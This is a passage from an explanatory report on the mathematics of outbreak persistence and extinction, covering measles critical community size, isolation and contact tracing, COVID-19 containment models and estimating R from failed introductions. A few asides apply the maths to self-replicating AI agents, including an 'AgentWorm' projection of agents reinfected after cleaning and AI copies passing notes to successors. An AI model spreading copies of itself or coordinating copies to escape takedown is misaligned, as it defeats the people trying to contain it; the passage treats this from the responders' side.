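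### Why early models predicted too many fade-outs

Cullen, Korobeinikov and Walker note in *Seasonality and critical community size for infectious diseases* (2003) that early stochastic models, which include chance, generally overestimated the critical size for measles. Such models commonly assumed that infected people recover at a constant rate, however long they have been ill. Under that assumption, some infections last a day and others several weeks, whereas real measles infections all last about the same time.

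Keeling and Grenfell used more realistic durations of infection in *Disease extinction and community size* (1997), and their result came much closer to the observed critical size. This is plausible because the few chains of infection left in a trough, like those started by founders, are less likely to die out if all infections last equally long.

But changing the durations also changes the epidemic cycles, and a model with deeper troughs has more fade-outs regardless of chance in individual cases. The 1997 result also seemed to conflict with rigorous mathematical theory. Keeling and Grenfell returned to the problem in *Understanding the persistence of measles* (2002). They adjusted the seasonality of each model until it reproduced the observed two-year cycle, and then compared how long measles persisted.

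*Resolving the impact of waiting time distributions on the persistence of measles* (2010) found that models with different distributions of infection times predict similar critical sizes if each is properly fitted to measles. How the models compare at other population sizes depends heavily on how researchers measure persistence, for example whether they count fade-outs after an epidemic or after an invasion. The later comparisons are fairer because they separate the effect of the durations from that of the cycles. For an assessor, getting the depth of the troughs right therefore probably matters more than choosing the exact distribution of infectious periods.

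### Burnout after the first wave

The critical community size applies to an infection that has settled into regular cycles. A new arrival must first survive the trough after its first wave, which is much deeper than the troughs in those cycles because almost everyone was susceptible at the start. When measles reached Greenland in 1951, Fiji in 1875 and the Faroe Islands in 1846, it infected the entire population within months, according to Conlan and Grenfell. A city of a million could therefore sustain established measles but lose it after a first introduction.

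A simple calculation gives the depth of this trough. Let s be the share of hosts still susceptible when the wave ends, d the average duration of an infection and L the average time before a host dies and a susceptible newborn replaces it. In a well-mixed population, s is the solution below 1 of

s = exp(−R0(1 − s)).

After the wave, the immune share starts at 1 − s and shrinks as newborns replace immune hosts. Cases can rise again when it reaches 1 − 1/R0, which takes a time

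T = L ln((1 − s)/(1 − 1/R0)).

Until then, each case infects fewer than one other on average. Adding up the decline over the whole period gives the fall in the natural logarithm of the number infected:

(L/d) × (1 − R0s − (R0 − 1)T/L).

The table applies these formulas to an infection that lasts 13 days on average, in a population with 20 births and 20 deaths per 1,000 people a year, so L is 50 years. The last column is the logarithmic fall divided by ln(10).

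| R0 | Still susceptible after the wave | New infections per case at that point | Years until cases can rise | Tenfold falls in the number infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.63 | 28 | 58 |
| 2.5 | 11% | 0.27 | 20 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 11 | 61 |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | Almost 0 | 5 | 32 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2.6 | 16 |

Even if everyone in the world were infected at once, ten tenfold falls would leave less than one case. The infection therefore burns out in every row, which agrees with the more careful analysis by Parsons and colleagues.

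The last column also shows why higher transmissibility doesn't always make persistence more likely. A low R0 produces a small wave that leaves many people susceptible, so cases decline slowly. A high R0 leaves almost nobody susceptible, but a few years of births are enough for cases to rise again. At intermediate values, cases decline steeply and take a long time to recover. In this calculation the trough is deepest at an R0 of about 2.57, the same value at which Parsons and colleagues found persistence least likely for the shortest infectious periods. The calculation ignores births during the wave, so it is less reliable for long infections, for which they put the least favourable R0 closer to 2.

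*Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination* (2026) also found a region of persistence at low R0, in a model where immunity wears off. The region appeared both in equations for the average epidemic and in simulations of individuals. A low R0 still gives a single founder no overall advantage, because its line is more likely to die out at the start.

Conlan and Grenfell think measles most likely became established anyway because people live in separate towns and villages. The infection takes longer to pass through them all, and can return to the first places once enough children have been born there. They reject the explanation that measles kept jumping from animals to people, because the jumps would be too infrequent to restart the epidemic in time.

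### Is there a sharp critical size?

Fade-outs become rarer as the population grows, but they don't stop at any particular size. Iceland, with less than half Fiji's population, had measles in almost as many months. The critical size also depends on what counts as persistence. Peel and colleagues defined the critical size as the one at which an infection has an even chance of lasting ten years, and noted that a shorter period would give a lower figure.

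Suppose, for illustration, that an established infection has a constant risk of extinction and that its expected lifetime rises tenfold with every 100,000 additional people. If it has an even chance of lasting ten years among 300,000 people, the chance is 0.1 per cent among 200,000, 11 per cent among 250,000, 80 per cent among 350,000 and 93 per cent among 400,000. If persistence means lasting one year instead of ten, the infection has an even chance of persisting among 200,000 people. The transition is narrow enough for "a few hundred thousand" to be a useful summary, but the virus may still die out in a city just above the threshold or last for years in one just below it.

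Equations for the average epidemic make the boundary between persistence and extinction look sharper than it is. In the 2026 model with waning immunity, an infection counted as extinct in the equations only if the average number infected fell below one. The transition was wider in simulations of individuals, because an infection sometimes died out even when the average never fell below one.

### Measles returns to the Americas

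Before vaccination, nearly every child was a potential host for measles. Since then, countries have tried to keep the susceptible share below 1/R0, so that imported cases start only short chains. Measles is officially considered endemic again if transmission has continued for at least 12 months. By that standard, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) found that Canada had endemic measles again, and in November 2025 it announced that the Americas as a region had lost their measles-free status (PAHO, 2025).

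A year later the United States, which had eliminated measles in 2000, lost its elimination status too, along with Mexico and Bolivia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026) reports that one chain of local transmission had lasted more than a year, and that the country had 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by 12 November. If each infection lasts 13 days, an average of about 220 people with confirmed cases were infected at any one time, close to the 210 in a city of 300,000 before vaccination. The comparison is rough, because many infections go unreported and the American cases belonged to more than one outbreak.

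The supply of hosts suggests that measles could persist in the United States. Vaccine coverage among American kindergarten children has fallen to 92.4 per cent, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). At about 3.6 million births a year, the remaining 7.6 per cent is some 270,000 children annually, more than 50 times the 5,000 that Black thought a scattered community might need to sustain the virus. But these children live among many immune people, and the virus has to reach one poorly vaccinated community after another before the chain of transmission breaks. If R0 is between 12 and 20, cases can multiply only where more than 5 to 8 per cent of people are susceptible. The unvaccinated share of kindergarten children is close to that threshold, so persistence probably depends on how clustered unvaccinated children are and how often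 infected people travel between the clusters.

Cases from neighbouring countries can also restart transmission. Guatemala had one confirmed case in 2025 (PAHO risk assessment, 2026) and 31,140 by 8 August 2026 (PAHO situation report, 2026). Canada's total fell from 5,436 in 2025 to 1,114 in the first 31 weeks of 2026. That fall could reflect vaccination, other controls or a shortage of susceptible people in the affected communities. If the shortage is the main reason, cases could rise again as more children are born there.

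### How fast hosts return and how long the replicator can wait

The survival of any established replicator depends on usable hosts returning before its last copies disappear. *Modeling the Potential Impact of Host Population Survival*, a study of tuberculosis, states the same condition for a disease that enters a new population.

If I copies are present when the decline begins, and each then leaves R new ones on average over a lifetime d, the expected number falls to one after a time

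d ln(I)/(1 − R).

With 10,000 infected people, 13-day infections and an R of 0.2, that is about 150 days. The refill time in the table above is 2.6 years even at an R0 of 20, so the infection would almost certainly die out first. A wave ten times as large would add only 37 days. After a first wave, a faster return of hosts or a longer-lasting infection helps the infection persist much more than a larger population does.

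Susceptible hosts are replenished faster if births are frequent or immunity wears off. Peel and colleagues found that infections in wild mammals persisted better when the animals had a higher population turnover, and worse when they recovered quickly. *The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* (2024) also found burnout less likely when immunity is short-lived. If immunity lasted one year on average in the earlier example with an R0 of 2.5, the number infected would fall by a factor of about 40 in the trough, instead of 10^83.

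Other replicators can outlast a long shortage of new hosts. The chickenpox virus stays dormant in the body and can become active years later, when new children have been born. Black estimated that chickenpox can persist in a community of fewer than 1,000 people, whereas measles needs several hundred thousand.

Software can avoid the trough if its hosts never become immune. In the AgentWorm projection, agents could be reinfected after being cleaned, so a wave didn't use up the supply of vulnerable agents. If cleaning also removed the vulnerability, the time needed to rebuild that supply would depend on how quickly people installed new vulnerable agents.

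## How to estimate the effect of early isolation and tracing

Isolation, tracing and similar measures raise the chance of extinction by changing the offspring distribution. To estimate their effect, an assessor works out the new distribution and solves the extinction equation again. This requires the full distribution, because two measures that lower the mean equally can give different values of q.

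### Slowing every copy or stopping some of them

A measure such as mask wearing cuts every copy's expected number of new copies by a fraction c. Isolation that works immediately stops a fraction c of copies from reproducing and leaves the others unaffected. Both reduce the mean number of new copies per copy from R0 to (1 − c)R0. Epiverse-TRACE's function for calculating the chance of an epidemic has a separate setting for each kind of control.

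If offspring numbers are geometric and a measure cuts every copy's output, q is 1/((1 − c)R0). If responders stop a fraction c of copies instead, a copy leaves no offspring with probability c and otherwise follows the old distribution, so

q = c + (1 − c)G(q).

For geometric offspring, the smaller solution is c + 1/R0, until this reaches 1. The table uses R0 = 2.

| Fraction c | Mean offspring | q if every copy's output falls by c | q if a fraction c of copies stops completely | Founders for a 95% chance of establishment |
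|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 in both cases |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 6 in both cases |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 8 or 11 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 17 or 29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

The two measures give different survival chances only because of how they affect the founders. Cutting output by a quarter has the same effect as removing each new copy with probability one in four before it reproduces. Stopping a quarter of all copies applies the same risk to the founders as well. A founder's line is therefore 1 − c times as likely to survive as under the cut in output, whatever the offspring distribution (25 per cent instead of 33 per cent in the example). If responders can find later copies but not the founders, the two measures work equally well.

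Responders do better still if they can pick out the most prolific copies. In the earlier example, one person in ten infects 25 others on average and everyone else infects 0.4. Health workers who isolated people at random would have to stop 65 per cent of those infected to bring the mean below one. They could also bring it below one by stopping three-quarters of the superspreaders, who are only 7.5 per cent of all infected people.

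However, controlling superspreaders doesn't make the end of an outbreak easier to predict. In simulations with k below one, *Sub-spreading events limit the reliable elimination of heterogeneous epidemics* found that the time at which officials could declare an outbreak over varied about as much under superspreader control as under uniform control.

### How much spread happens before symptoms

Isolation can prevent only the infections that would have happened after it begins. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this into a criterion. Their θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never have any. If isolation starts as soon as symptoms appear and prevents a fraction ε of later transmission, the mean falls from R0 to

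R0(1 − ε + εθ).

With perfect isolation (ε = 1), this is R0θ, the number of people each case infects while showing no symptoms. So isolation alone can be relied on to end an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0. The last column of the table gives this limit for the four infections that Fraser and colleagues compared.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could control |
|---|---|---|---|
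| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | At least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 5 or more |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | 80 to 100% | 1 to 1.25 |

Isolation doesn't have to be perfect to control SARS. With an R0 of 4 and a θ of 11 per cent, isolation that is 90 per cent effective lowers the mean to 0.8, though at 75 per cent effectiveness it is still 1.3. Fraser and colleagues concluded that smallpox would need contact tracing as well, and that pandemic influenza would be very hard to control even with 90 per cent effective quarantine and tracing. HIV spreads mostly before AIDS develops, so these measures would have done little against its early spread. These conclusions broadly match past experience. *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020) reports that isolation and tracing worked against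 smallpox and SARS, partly worked against foot-and-mouth disease and probably don't work against influenza.

An outbreak that fails the criterion may still die out by chance while it is small. With an R0 of 4, a θ of 20 per cent and 90 per cent effective isolation, each case of a smallpox-like infection infects an average of 1.12 other people. If the number infected by each case follows a geometric distribution, an outbreak that starts with one case still has an 89 per cent chance of dying out.

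Delays always raise θ, because it then has to include all transmission before isolation. Tracing can offset these delays, because health workers can quarantine contacts before they infect others. In Fraser and colleagues' simulations, tracing reduced transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90 per cent effective. They warn that simple formulas overestimate the benefit when isolation is less complete. Tracers usually learn about contacts from isolated cases, so if they miss a case, they are likely to miss the people that person infected too.

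### How often simulated COVID-19 outbreaks were contained

Early in the pandemic, *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) used a branching process to estimate how often isolation and contact tracing would control an outbreak. The simulations started with 5, 20 or 40 cases and an R0 of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. The number of people each case could infect followed a negative binomial distribution with a k of 0.16, the estimate for SARS. Each possible infection had a date and took place only if the infectious person was not in isolation by then.

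In the simulations, symptoms began an average of 5.8 days after infection. Cases that tracers missed went into isolation an average of 3.8 days after symptoms began in some simulations (as in Singapore late in the SARS outbreak) and 9.1 days after in others (as in Wuhan early in 2020). Contacts whom tracers found went into isolation as soon as they had symptoms. The share of contacts found ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

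Hellewell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They counted an outbreak as controlled if it caused no new infections between 12 and 16 weeks after the first cases, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

The central scenario assumed an R0 of 2.5, 20 starting cases, the short delay, 15 per cent of transmission before symptoms and no asymptomatic cases. If tracers found 80 per cent of contacts, 89 per cent of outbreaks were controlled. This fell to 31 per cent with the long delay, and to 37 per cent with the short delay if 10 per cent of cases never developed symptoms.

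The share of contacts that tracers had to find also depended on R0. In most scenarios with an R0 of 1.5, finding fewer than half was enough. Controlling most outbreaks required tracing more than 70 per cent of contacts at an R0 of 2.5 and more than 90 per cent at 3.5. With 40 starting cases and an R0 of 2.5 or 3.5, control was feasible only if less than 1 per cent of transmission happened before symptoms.

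Hellewell and colleagues write in their abstract that highly effective tracing and isolation would control a new outbreak in most scenarios. In their discussion, however, they write that these measures alone are insufficient in most plausible scenarios. Both statements can be true if tracing is rarely highly effective in practice.

Some of the successes are due to chance. When outbreaks started with five cases, isolation and chance extinction together ended more than 40 per cent of them without any tracing. A real outbreak that ends early is therefore weak evidence that the response worked. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) treat fade-out by chance and control by public health measures as fundamentally different outcomes.

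### What each doubling costs

Until someone notices an outbreak, the number of lines that have to end keeps growing. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time of cases as roughly

ln(2) × Tg/(R0 − 1),

where Tg is the mean generation interval. With an R0 of 2.5 and a generation interval of 6.5 days, cases double about every three days.

Suppose five cases arrive on day 0, their number grows at this average rate, and tracers find 80 per cent of contacts once the response begins. In the table, the chances for 20 cases come from Hellewell and colleagues, and the others follow from the rule qⁿ for independent lines.

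| Day the response begins | Lines that must all end | Chance of control, isolation after 3.8 days | Chance of control, isolation after 9.1 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97% | 75% |
| 6 | 20 | 89% | 31% |
| 9 | 40 | 79% | 10% |
| 12 | 80 | 63% | 1% |
| 15 | 160 | 39% | Less than 0.1% |

Each doubling of the number of starting cases squares the chance of control. Hellewell and colleagues also found that tracing 80 per cent of contacts controlled fewer than 80 per cent of outbreaks with 40 starting cases, which fits this rule.

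Detecting the outbreak late increases the number of lines of transmission, and isolating cases slowly makes each line harder to end. A response that begins nine days late but isolates cases quickly has a 79 per cent chance of success, about the same as the 75 per cent chance for one that begins immediately but isolates them slowly.

The table assumes that tracers can handle any number of cases. In Hellewell and colleagues' simulations, many of the outbreaks that were controlled had 25 to 100 people fall ill in the worst week. If each case had 20 contacts, tracers would have to follow up 2,000 people for 100 cases. When there are too many cases to handle, tracers find a smaller share of contacts, and each case infects more people on average. This can work like a strong Allee effect, with each case infecting fewer than one person on average while cases are few, and more than one once they overwhelm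 the tracers.

Recognising the disease may be the hardest part of containing an outbreak. *Containing the Threat*, a 2004 article on Ebola, notes that well-tried procedures generally work once health authorities have recognised an outbreak, but that recognition depends on an alert health worker noticing an unusual illness or cluster of cases. Early detection may still not be enough in a crowded city. *Model-Informed Risk Assessment and Decision Making for an Emerging Infectious Disease* simulated the arrival of Ebola in Papua New Guinea. Finding most cases was enough to make control likely in sparsely populated areas, but in the capital, Port Moresby, people also had to change their behaviour. Extra isolation beds and health workers made little difference in either setting.

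### Which assumptions were too hopeful

Hellewell and colleagues assumed that isolation prevents all further transmission, that every case with symptoms is eventually detected, and that tracing capacity is unlimited. They acknowledged that relaxing the first two assumptions would lower the chance of control. They also made one pessimistic assumption, that contacts who still felt well would not go into quarantine.

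The most damaging assumption was probably that few people spread the virus without symptoms. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and people who fall ill cause 15 per cent of their infections before symptoms appear. If everyone eventually has symptoms, perfect isolation lowers the mean number of people each case infects to about 0.4. If 40 per cent of infected people never have symptoms but are just as infectious, θ, the share of transmission that occurs without symptoms, rises to 49 per cent. The mean is then 1.2, so isolation alone no longer guarantees that the outbreak ends.

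Widespread testing and contact tracing can find some of these people. But *Assessing the Effectiveness of Isolation and Contact-Tracing Interventions for Early Transmission Dynamics*, which modelled the outbreak in South Korea, concluded that hidden cases make it nearly impossible to trace every contact. Isolation and tracing worked in that model when there were few initial cases and the response was prompt.

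Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020), in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, combined a model with a survey of more than 5,800 people's social encounters. They predicted that with effective tracing, fewer than one case in six would infect anyone whom tracers missed. This fraction alone doesn't determine whether an outbreak would end, because it leaves out how many untraced infections each of those cases causes. If nearly one case in six caused seven untraced infections, the average across all cases would still be more than one.

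Speed matters as much as coverage. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review of 32 studies, concluded that health workers need to isolate a person and quarantine at least 80 per cent of their contacts within two to three days of the person's first symptoms. In one model, a response of this kind lowered the reproduction number from 2.2 to 0.57. The 18 modelling studies show what prompt and thorough tracing could achieve, but not whether health services can achieve it. The 14 observational studies also linked tracing to better control, but the review rated the certainty of their evidence as very low.

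Tracing backwards, to find who infected a known case, can uncover many more infections than tracing forwards if reproduction is very unequal. A prolific spreader is more likely than others to be the source of any given case. If offspring numbers follow a negative binomial distribution with mean R, the source of a randomly chosen case has infected

R(1 + 1/k)

other people on average. With Hellewell and colleagues' values of 2.5 for R and 0.16 for k, that is about 18 people, whereas the known case will infect only 2.5 on average. With Poisson offspring, both figures would be 2.5.

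Backward tracing can also find a source who never had symptoms, and through that person a branch of the outbreak that tracers would otherwise miss. Hellewell and colleagues' model did not allow for this, so people infected by a case without symptoms always escaped tracing. But the 18 others were infected at around the same time as the known case, so if the generation interval is short, many will already have infected more people by the time tracers reach them.

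### SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2020

Average transmissibility doesn't explain why health authorities contained SARS but not COVID-19. Fraser and colleagues put the R0 of SARS in Hong Kong at 2 to 4, and most early estimates for COVID-19 fell within the range of 1.5 to 3.5 that Hellewell and colleagues used.

SARS and COVID-19 differed greatly in when infected people transmitted the virus. The amount of virus in SARS patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies found no confirmed transmission from people without symptoms. Health workers therefore had several days to isolate a patient before the most infectious period. In Hong Kong, control succeeded even though patients still took two days or more to reach hospital throughout the outbreak. In the 2026 review, Thompson and colleagues say a key reason the COVID-19 virus still circulates is that a large share of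 infections came from people without symptoms. SARS caused about 800 deaths before it disappeared, while COVID-19 has caused millions.

Some places nevertheless contained COVID-19 for a time. Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation*, report that Taiwan stopped local transmission in early 2020 by combining isolation and tracing with masks. Hong Kong recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months. Masks reduce transmission even from people who don't know they are infected, so they can prevent some of the transmission that isolation misses. Hong Kong and Taiwan acted while they had few cases, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the same measures would have worked after cases had doubled several more times.

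### What responders need to measure

For a rough estimate, an assessor can start with the share of copies that responders find, f, and the share of a found copy's offspring that it has already produced by then, b. The mean becomes

R0(1 − f(1 − b)),

which is Fraser and colleagues' formula in a form that also suits the takedown of software copies. For example, suppose R0 is 2, responders find 60 per cent of copies, and each of those has already produced a quarter of its offspring. The mean falls to 1.1. If both found and missed copies have geometric offspring numbers, q rises from 0.50 to 0.94, and the chance that five founders all fail rises from 3 to 72 per cent. Finding 70 per cent of copies, or finding the same 60 per cent early enough to halve b, would lower the mean to 0.95 and make extinction certain.

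To estimate what fraction of cases they find, tracers can check how many new cases were already on a contact list. If 30 in 100 were not, tracing missed at least 30 per cent of detected cases. The share missed among all cases is probably higher, because cases without symptoms are less likely to be counted.

Delays in finding cases matter in relation to the generation interval, so three days may be acceptable for one infection and far too slow for another. Variation in the delay matters as well as the average. Southall and colleagues report that, at the same R0, a major outbreak is less likely when some people report illness quickly and others slowly than when everyone reports at the average rate. For example, if the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 2, one case has a 50 per cent chance of starting a major outbreak. The chance falls to 35 per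 cent if half of cases have a mean of 0.5 and the other half a mean of 3.5.

Finding one copy can lead to others through contact lists, shared venues and backward tracing, which can each raise f above the share of copies that would be found separately. These methods help less when transmission happens between strangers or when people won't name their contacts.

Early contact tracing can show what share of infections came from people who had no symptoms at the time. Fraser and colleagues thought that data on the first few hundred cases could be enough to estimate this share. Later estimates need care because the share can rise when isolation is working, since people who isolate when they fall ill infect fewer others after symptoms appear. If each copy leaves more than one successor on average before it shows any sign, removing every copy at the first sign can't guarantee extinction. Responders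 then have to find copies before any sign appears, or use measures that reduce how many successors each copy leaves.

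## How to add up many introductions and learn from failed ones

Responders who stop 95 per cent of introductions will probably fail in the end if new ones keep arriving. If each introduction independently has probability p of establishing, the chance that at least one of N establishes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each introduction independently has a 5 per cent chance of establishing, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent for 20 introductions and 95 per cent for 60. When the chance per introduction, p, is small, this risk depends almost entirely on Np, where N is the number of introductions. Halving N therefore lowers the risk about as much as halving p.

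The same sum gives the chance of at least one unusually large outbreak, and small errors in the offspring distribution can change that chance about a hundredfold. Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, studied the outbreak that began at Disney theme parks in California in December 2014 and reached 147 American cases. They assumed 60 introductions of measles a year. With the best estimates from 2001 to 2011, an R of 0.52 and a k of 0.27, an outbreak that large should occur in the country about once in 14,200 years. With an R of 0.60 and a k of 0.18, at the edges of the confidence intervals, it should occur once every 140 years.

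### Introductions that succeed or fail together

Suppose that one season in ten is favourable, and that an introduction has a 50 per cent chance of establishing in a favourable season and no chance in any other. The average p is 5 per cent. If 60 introductions arrive in 60 different seasons, the chance that at least one establishes is 95 per cent, as before. If ten arrive in each of six seasons, the chance is 47 per cent, and if all 60 arrive in one season, it is 10 per cent. The expected number of successes is three in every case, but when all the introductions share one season, there are usually none and occasionally about 30.

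If the shared cause lasts, waiting for another season doesn't improve the replicator's chances. If there is an even chance that p is zero everywhere, no number of introductions can raise the chance of success above 50 per cent.

### What a run of failures shows

After n independent failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that would produce n failures in a row only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n. That is 15 per cent for 20 failures (the exact figure is 13.9) and 5 per cent for 60.

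This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if p is at the bound after 60 failures, the next 60 introductions have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but the chance is still about 50 per cent under the more neutral assumption that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand.

Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, applied similar reasoning to animal infections that occasionally reach people. They used a looser bound, the largest p that gives n introductions at least an even chance of all failing, which is about 0.7/n. This bound never reaches zero, so no number of failures can prove that an infection is unable to establish. They also argued that failures after the first 100 add little information. Each one does add little, but 1,000 failures lower the bound to a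 tenth of its value after 100, which matters if thousands more introductions are likely.

The bound applies only while the replicator and the defences against it stay the same. The failures also have to be independent. In the example with seasons, 60 failures in one season show little except that the season was probably bad. The bound doesn't hold if later attempts benefit from earlier ones, as they might if AI copies passed notes to their successors.

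### Estimating R from the sizes of failed outbreaks

Failed introductions are more informative if investigators know how large each one grew. With Poisson offspring, the probability that an outbreak from one founder ends after exactly z cases, counting the founder, is

exp(−Rz)(Rz)ᶻ⁻¹/z!.

At R = 0.5, this gives a 61 per cent chance that an outbreak has one case, 18 per cent that it has two and 8 per cent that it has three. If R is below one, the value that makes the observed outbreak sizes most probable is the share of all cases that were infected locally, which equals one minus the ratio of outbreaks to cases. Suppose ten founders arrive. Seven infect nobody, two start outbreaks of two cases each and one starts an outbreak of four. Five of the 15 cases were infected locally, so the estimate of R is 5/15, or 0.33.

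Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) showed in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* that the same estimate holds when the number of offspring follows a negative binomial distribution. They applied it to monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1980 to 1984 and found an R of 0.30, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.40. Detailed contact tracing gave an identical result. Investigators need to know how many people in each cluster caught the virus from animals, because treating several founders as one makes the estimate of R too high.

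Sizes alone can't show which side of one R is on, because each R above one leaves the same pattern of failures as a counterpart below one (0.5 for an R of 2 with geometric offspring). Waxman and Nouvellet (2019), in *Sub- or supercritical transmissibilities in a finite disease outbreak*, give the counterpart as

R × q^(1 + 1/k),

where q is the extinction probability at the higher R. In the example with ten founders, the counterpart of 0.33 is about 2.2. What separates the two is that all ten outbreaks died out. At an R of 2.2, each would have had only a 15 per cent chance of doing so, and all ten would have died out about five times in a billion. That argument fails if the investigator collected only outbreaks that had died out.

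Waxman and Nouvellet also conclude that, if little else is known about R, a very small failed outbreak leaves more risk of a future epidemic than a moderately large one. With Poisson offspring, an outbreak that ends after one case is about eight times as probable at an R of 0.9 as at 3. An outbreak that ends after ten cases is about 26,000 times as probable at 0.9 as at 3, because an infection with an R of 3 that reaches ten cases almost never stops there.

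Nishiura, Yan and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the transmission potential of supercritical processes*, assumed an R above one when they analysed minor outbreaks of pneumonic plague. With a geometric offspring distribution, they estimated R at 1.16 (95 per cent interval 0.97 to 1.38). An R of 0.86 fits the outbreak sizes equally well, so their estimate is a cautious planning figure, not evidence that plague can cause a major epidemic.

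Ueda, Kobayashi and Nishiura (2022), in *Basic reproduction number of the COVID-19 Delta variant*, used the method on COVID-19 clusters from early 2020 in Wakayama, a Japanese prefecture with thorough contact tracing. Of the 25 recorded clusters, they left out the 11 with a single case, because investigators were more likely to have missed such cases. From the other 14, they estimated an R0 of 3.78 and a k of 0.236.

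Ueda and colleagues reasonably assumed that R0 was above one because the virus had caused a pandemic. But by Waxman and Nouvellet's formula, an R of about 0.35 would fit the same clusters just as well. From these clusters alone, nobody could have told before the pandemic whether the virus was harmless or about to spread around the world. The published interval for R0, 3.72 to 3.83, also looks far too narrow for 14 clusters, especially as they suspected that a single cluster of 15 had distorted the fit.

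### Failures that nobody notices

Failed introductions are easy to miss, whether they are single mild infections or computer viruses that never spread. Suppose that five of 1,000 introductions establish, and that investigators notice every success but only one failure in ten. They count five successes in about 105 introductions and estimate p at 4.8 per cent, when it is really 0.5 per cent. For the next 60 introductions, they would predict a 95 per cent chance of at least one success instead of 26 per cent. The error disappears if they count future introductions in the same incomplete way, because that count is too low by about the same factor as p is too high.

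As with contact-tracing data, cases missed at random make the estimate of R too low. But according to Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, if investigators who notice one case then find all the others in its outbreak, they miss mainly the small outbreaks, and the estimate is too high. In the example with ten founders, suppose that investigators have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each case and trace the whole outbreak once they notice one. On average, they would notice between two and three of the ten outbreaks, and their estimate of R would be about 0.48 instead of 0.33. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that these errors were small when investigators detected at least 80 per cent of cases.

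### Outbreaks large enough to study are the lucky ones

Investigators who fit a deterministic model only to major outbreaks overestimate R0. The model tracks the average size of all outbreaks, including those that die out, and surviving outbreaks are larger on average.

*Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks* (Ali, Overton and colleagues, 2023) tested standard deterministic models on a million simulated major outbreaks, each with an R0 of 1.5 and one initial case. The models overestimated R0 on average.

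The constant-rate model shows where the error comes from. The average of all outbreaks grows at rate β − γ, where β is the rate of infection and γ the rate of recovery. The average of the outbreaks that are still going grows at

β − γ + γu,

where u is the chance that such an outbreak has exactly one infected host. At the start u is one, so the growth rate is β. The only infected host in a surviving outbreak can't yet have recovered without infecting anyone. As the outbreak grows, u falls towards zero and the extra growth disappears.

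With an R0 of 1.5, outbreaks average 148 infected hosts after ten infectious periods if all are counted, and 443 if only the survivors are. Steady growth from one host to 443 in that time would require an R0 of about 1.6. The same calculation after only five infectious periods gives 1.7.

When Ali and colleagues fitted a model of surviving outbreaks instead, the estimates centred on the true value. The bias is worst with few founders or an R0 close to one, when many outbreaks fail. It doesn't arise if the fit begins once enough hosts are infected that extinction is very unlikely. They showed the bias only in simple models with a known recovery rate, but expected it in other models too. *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* also reports overestimates for small outbreaks, in simulated epidemics starting in six Italian provinces.

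Choosing an outbreak because it was large causes the same bias even when R is below one. If the 131 Californian cases in the Disney outbreak all came from one founder, the estimate of R would be 130/131, or 0.99. Blumberg and colleagues avoided most of this bias by leaving out transmission at the parks. They started with the 40 Californians exposed there and counted the 91 later cases in the state, which gave an R of 0.69 (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 1.04). That isn't significantly different from the earlier estimate of 0.52.

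### Variants that arise before the chain ends

A replicator with an R0 below one always dies out if it stays the same. Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, calculated how often it might change before dying out. In their model, offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, and each new infection has a probability µ of carrying a variant with an R0 above one. The introduction succeeds if a variant appears before the chain of infections ends and the variant's line then survives.

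A founder with an R0 below one causes R0/(1 − R0) later infections on average, counting the whole chain. Each of these is another opportunity for a variant, so for small µ the chance of establishment is roughly

µ × R0/(1 − R0) × (chance that the variant's line survives).

The table uses a µ of one in 1,000 and a variant with an R0 of 1.5, whose line survives 58 per cent of the time. The last two columns come from the full extinction equations.

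| R0 of the introduced strain | Average later infections per introduction | Chance that one introduction establishes | Chance that at least one of 200 establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.23% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.51% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.99% | 86% |

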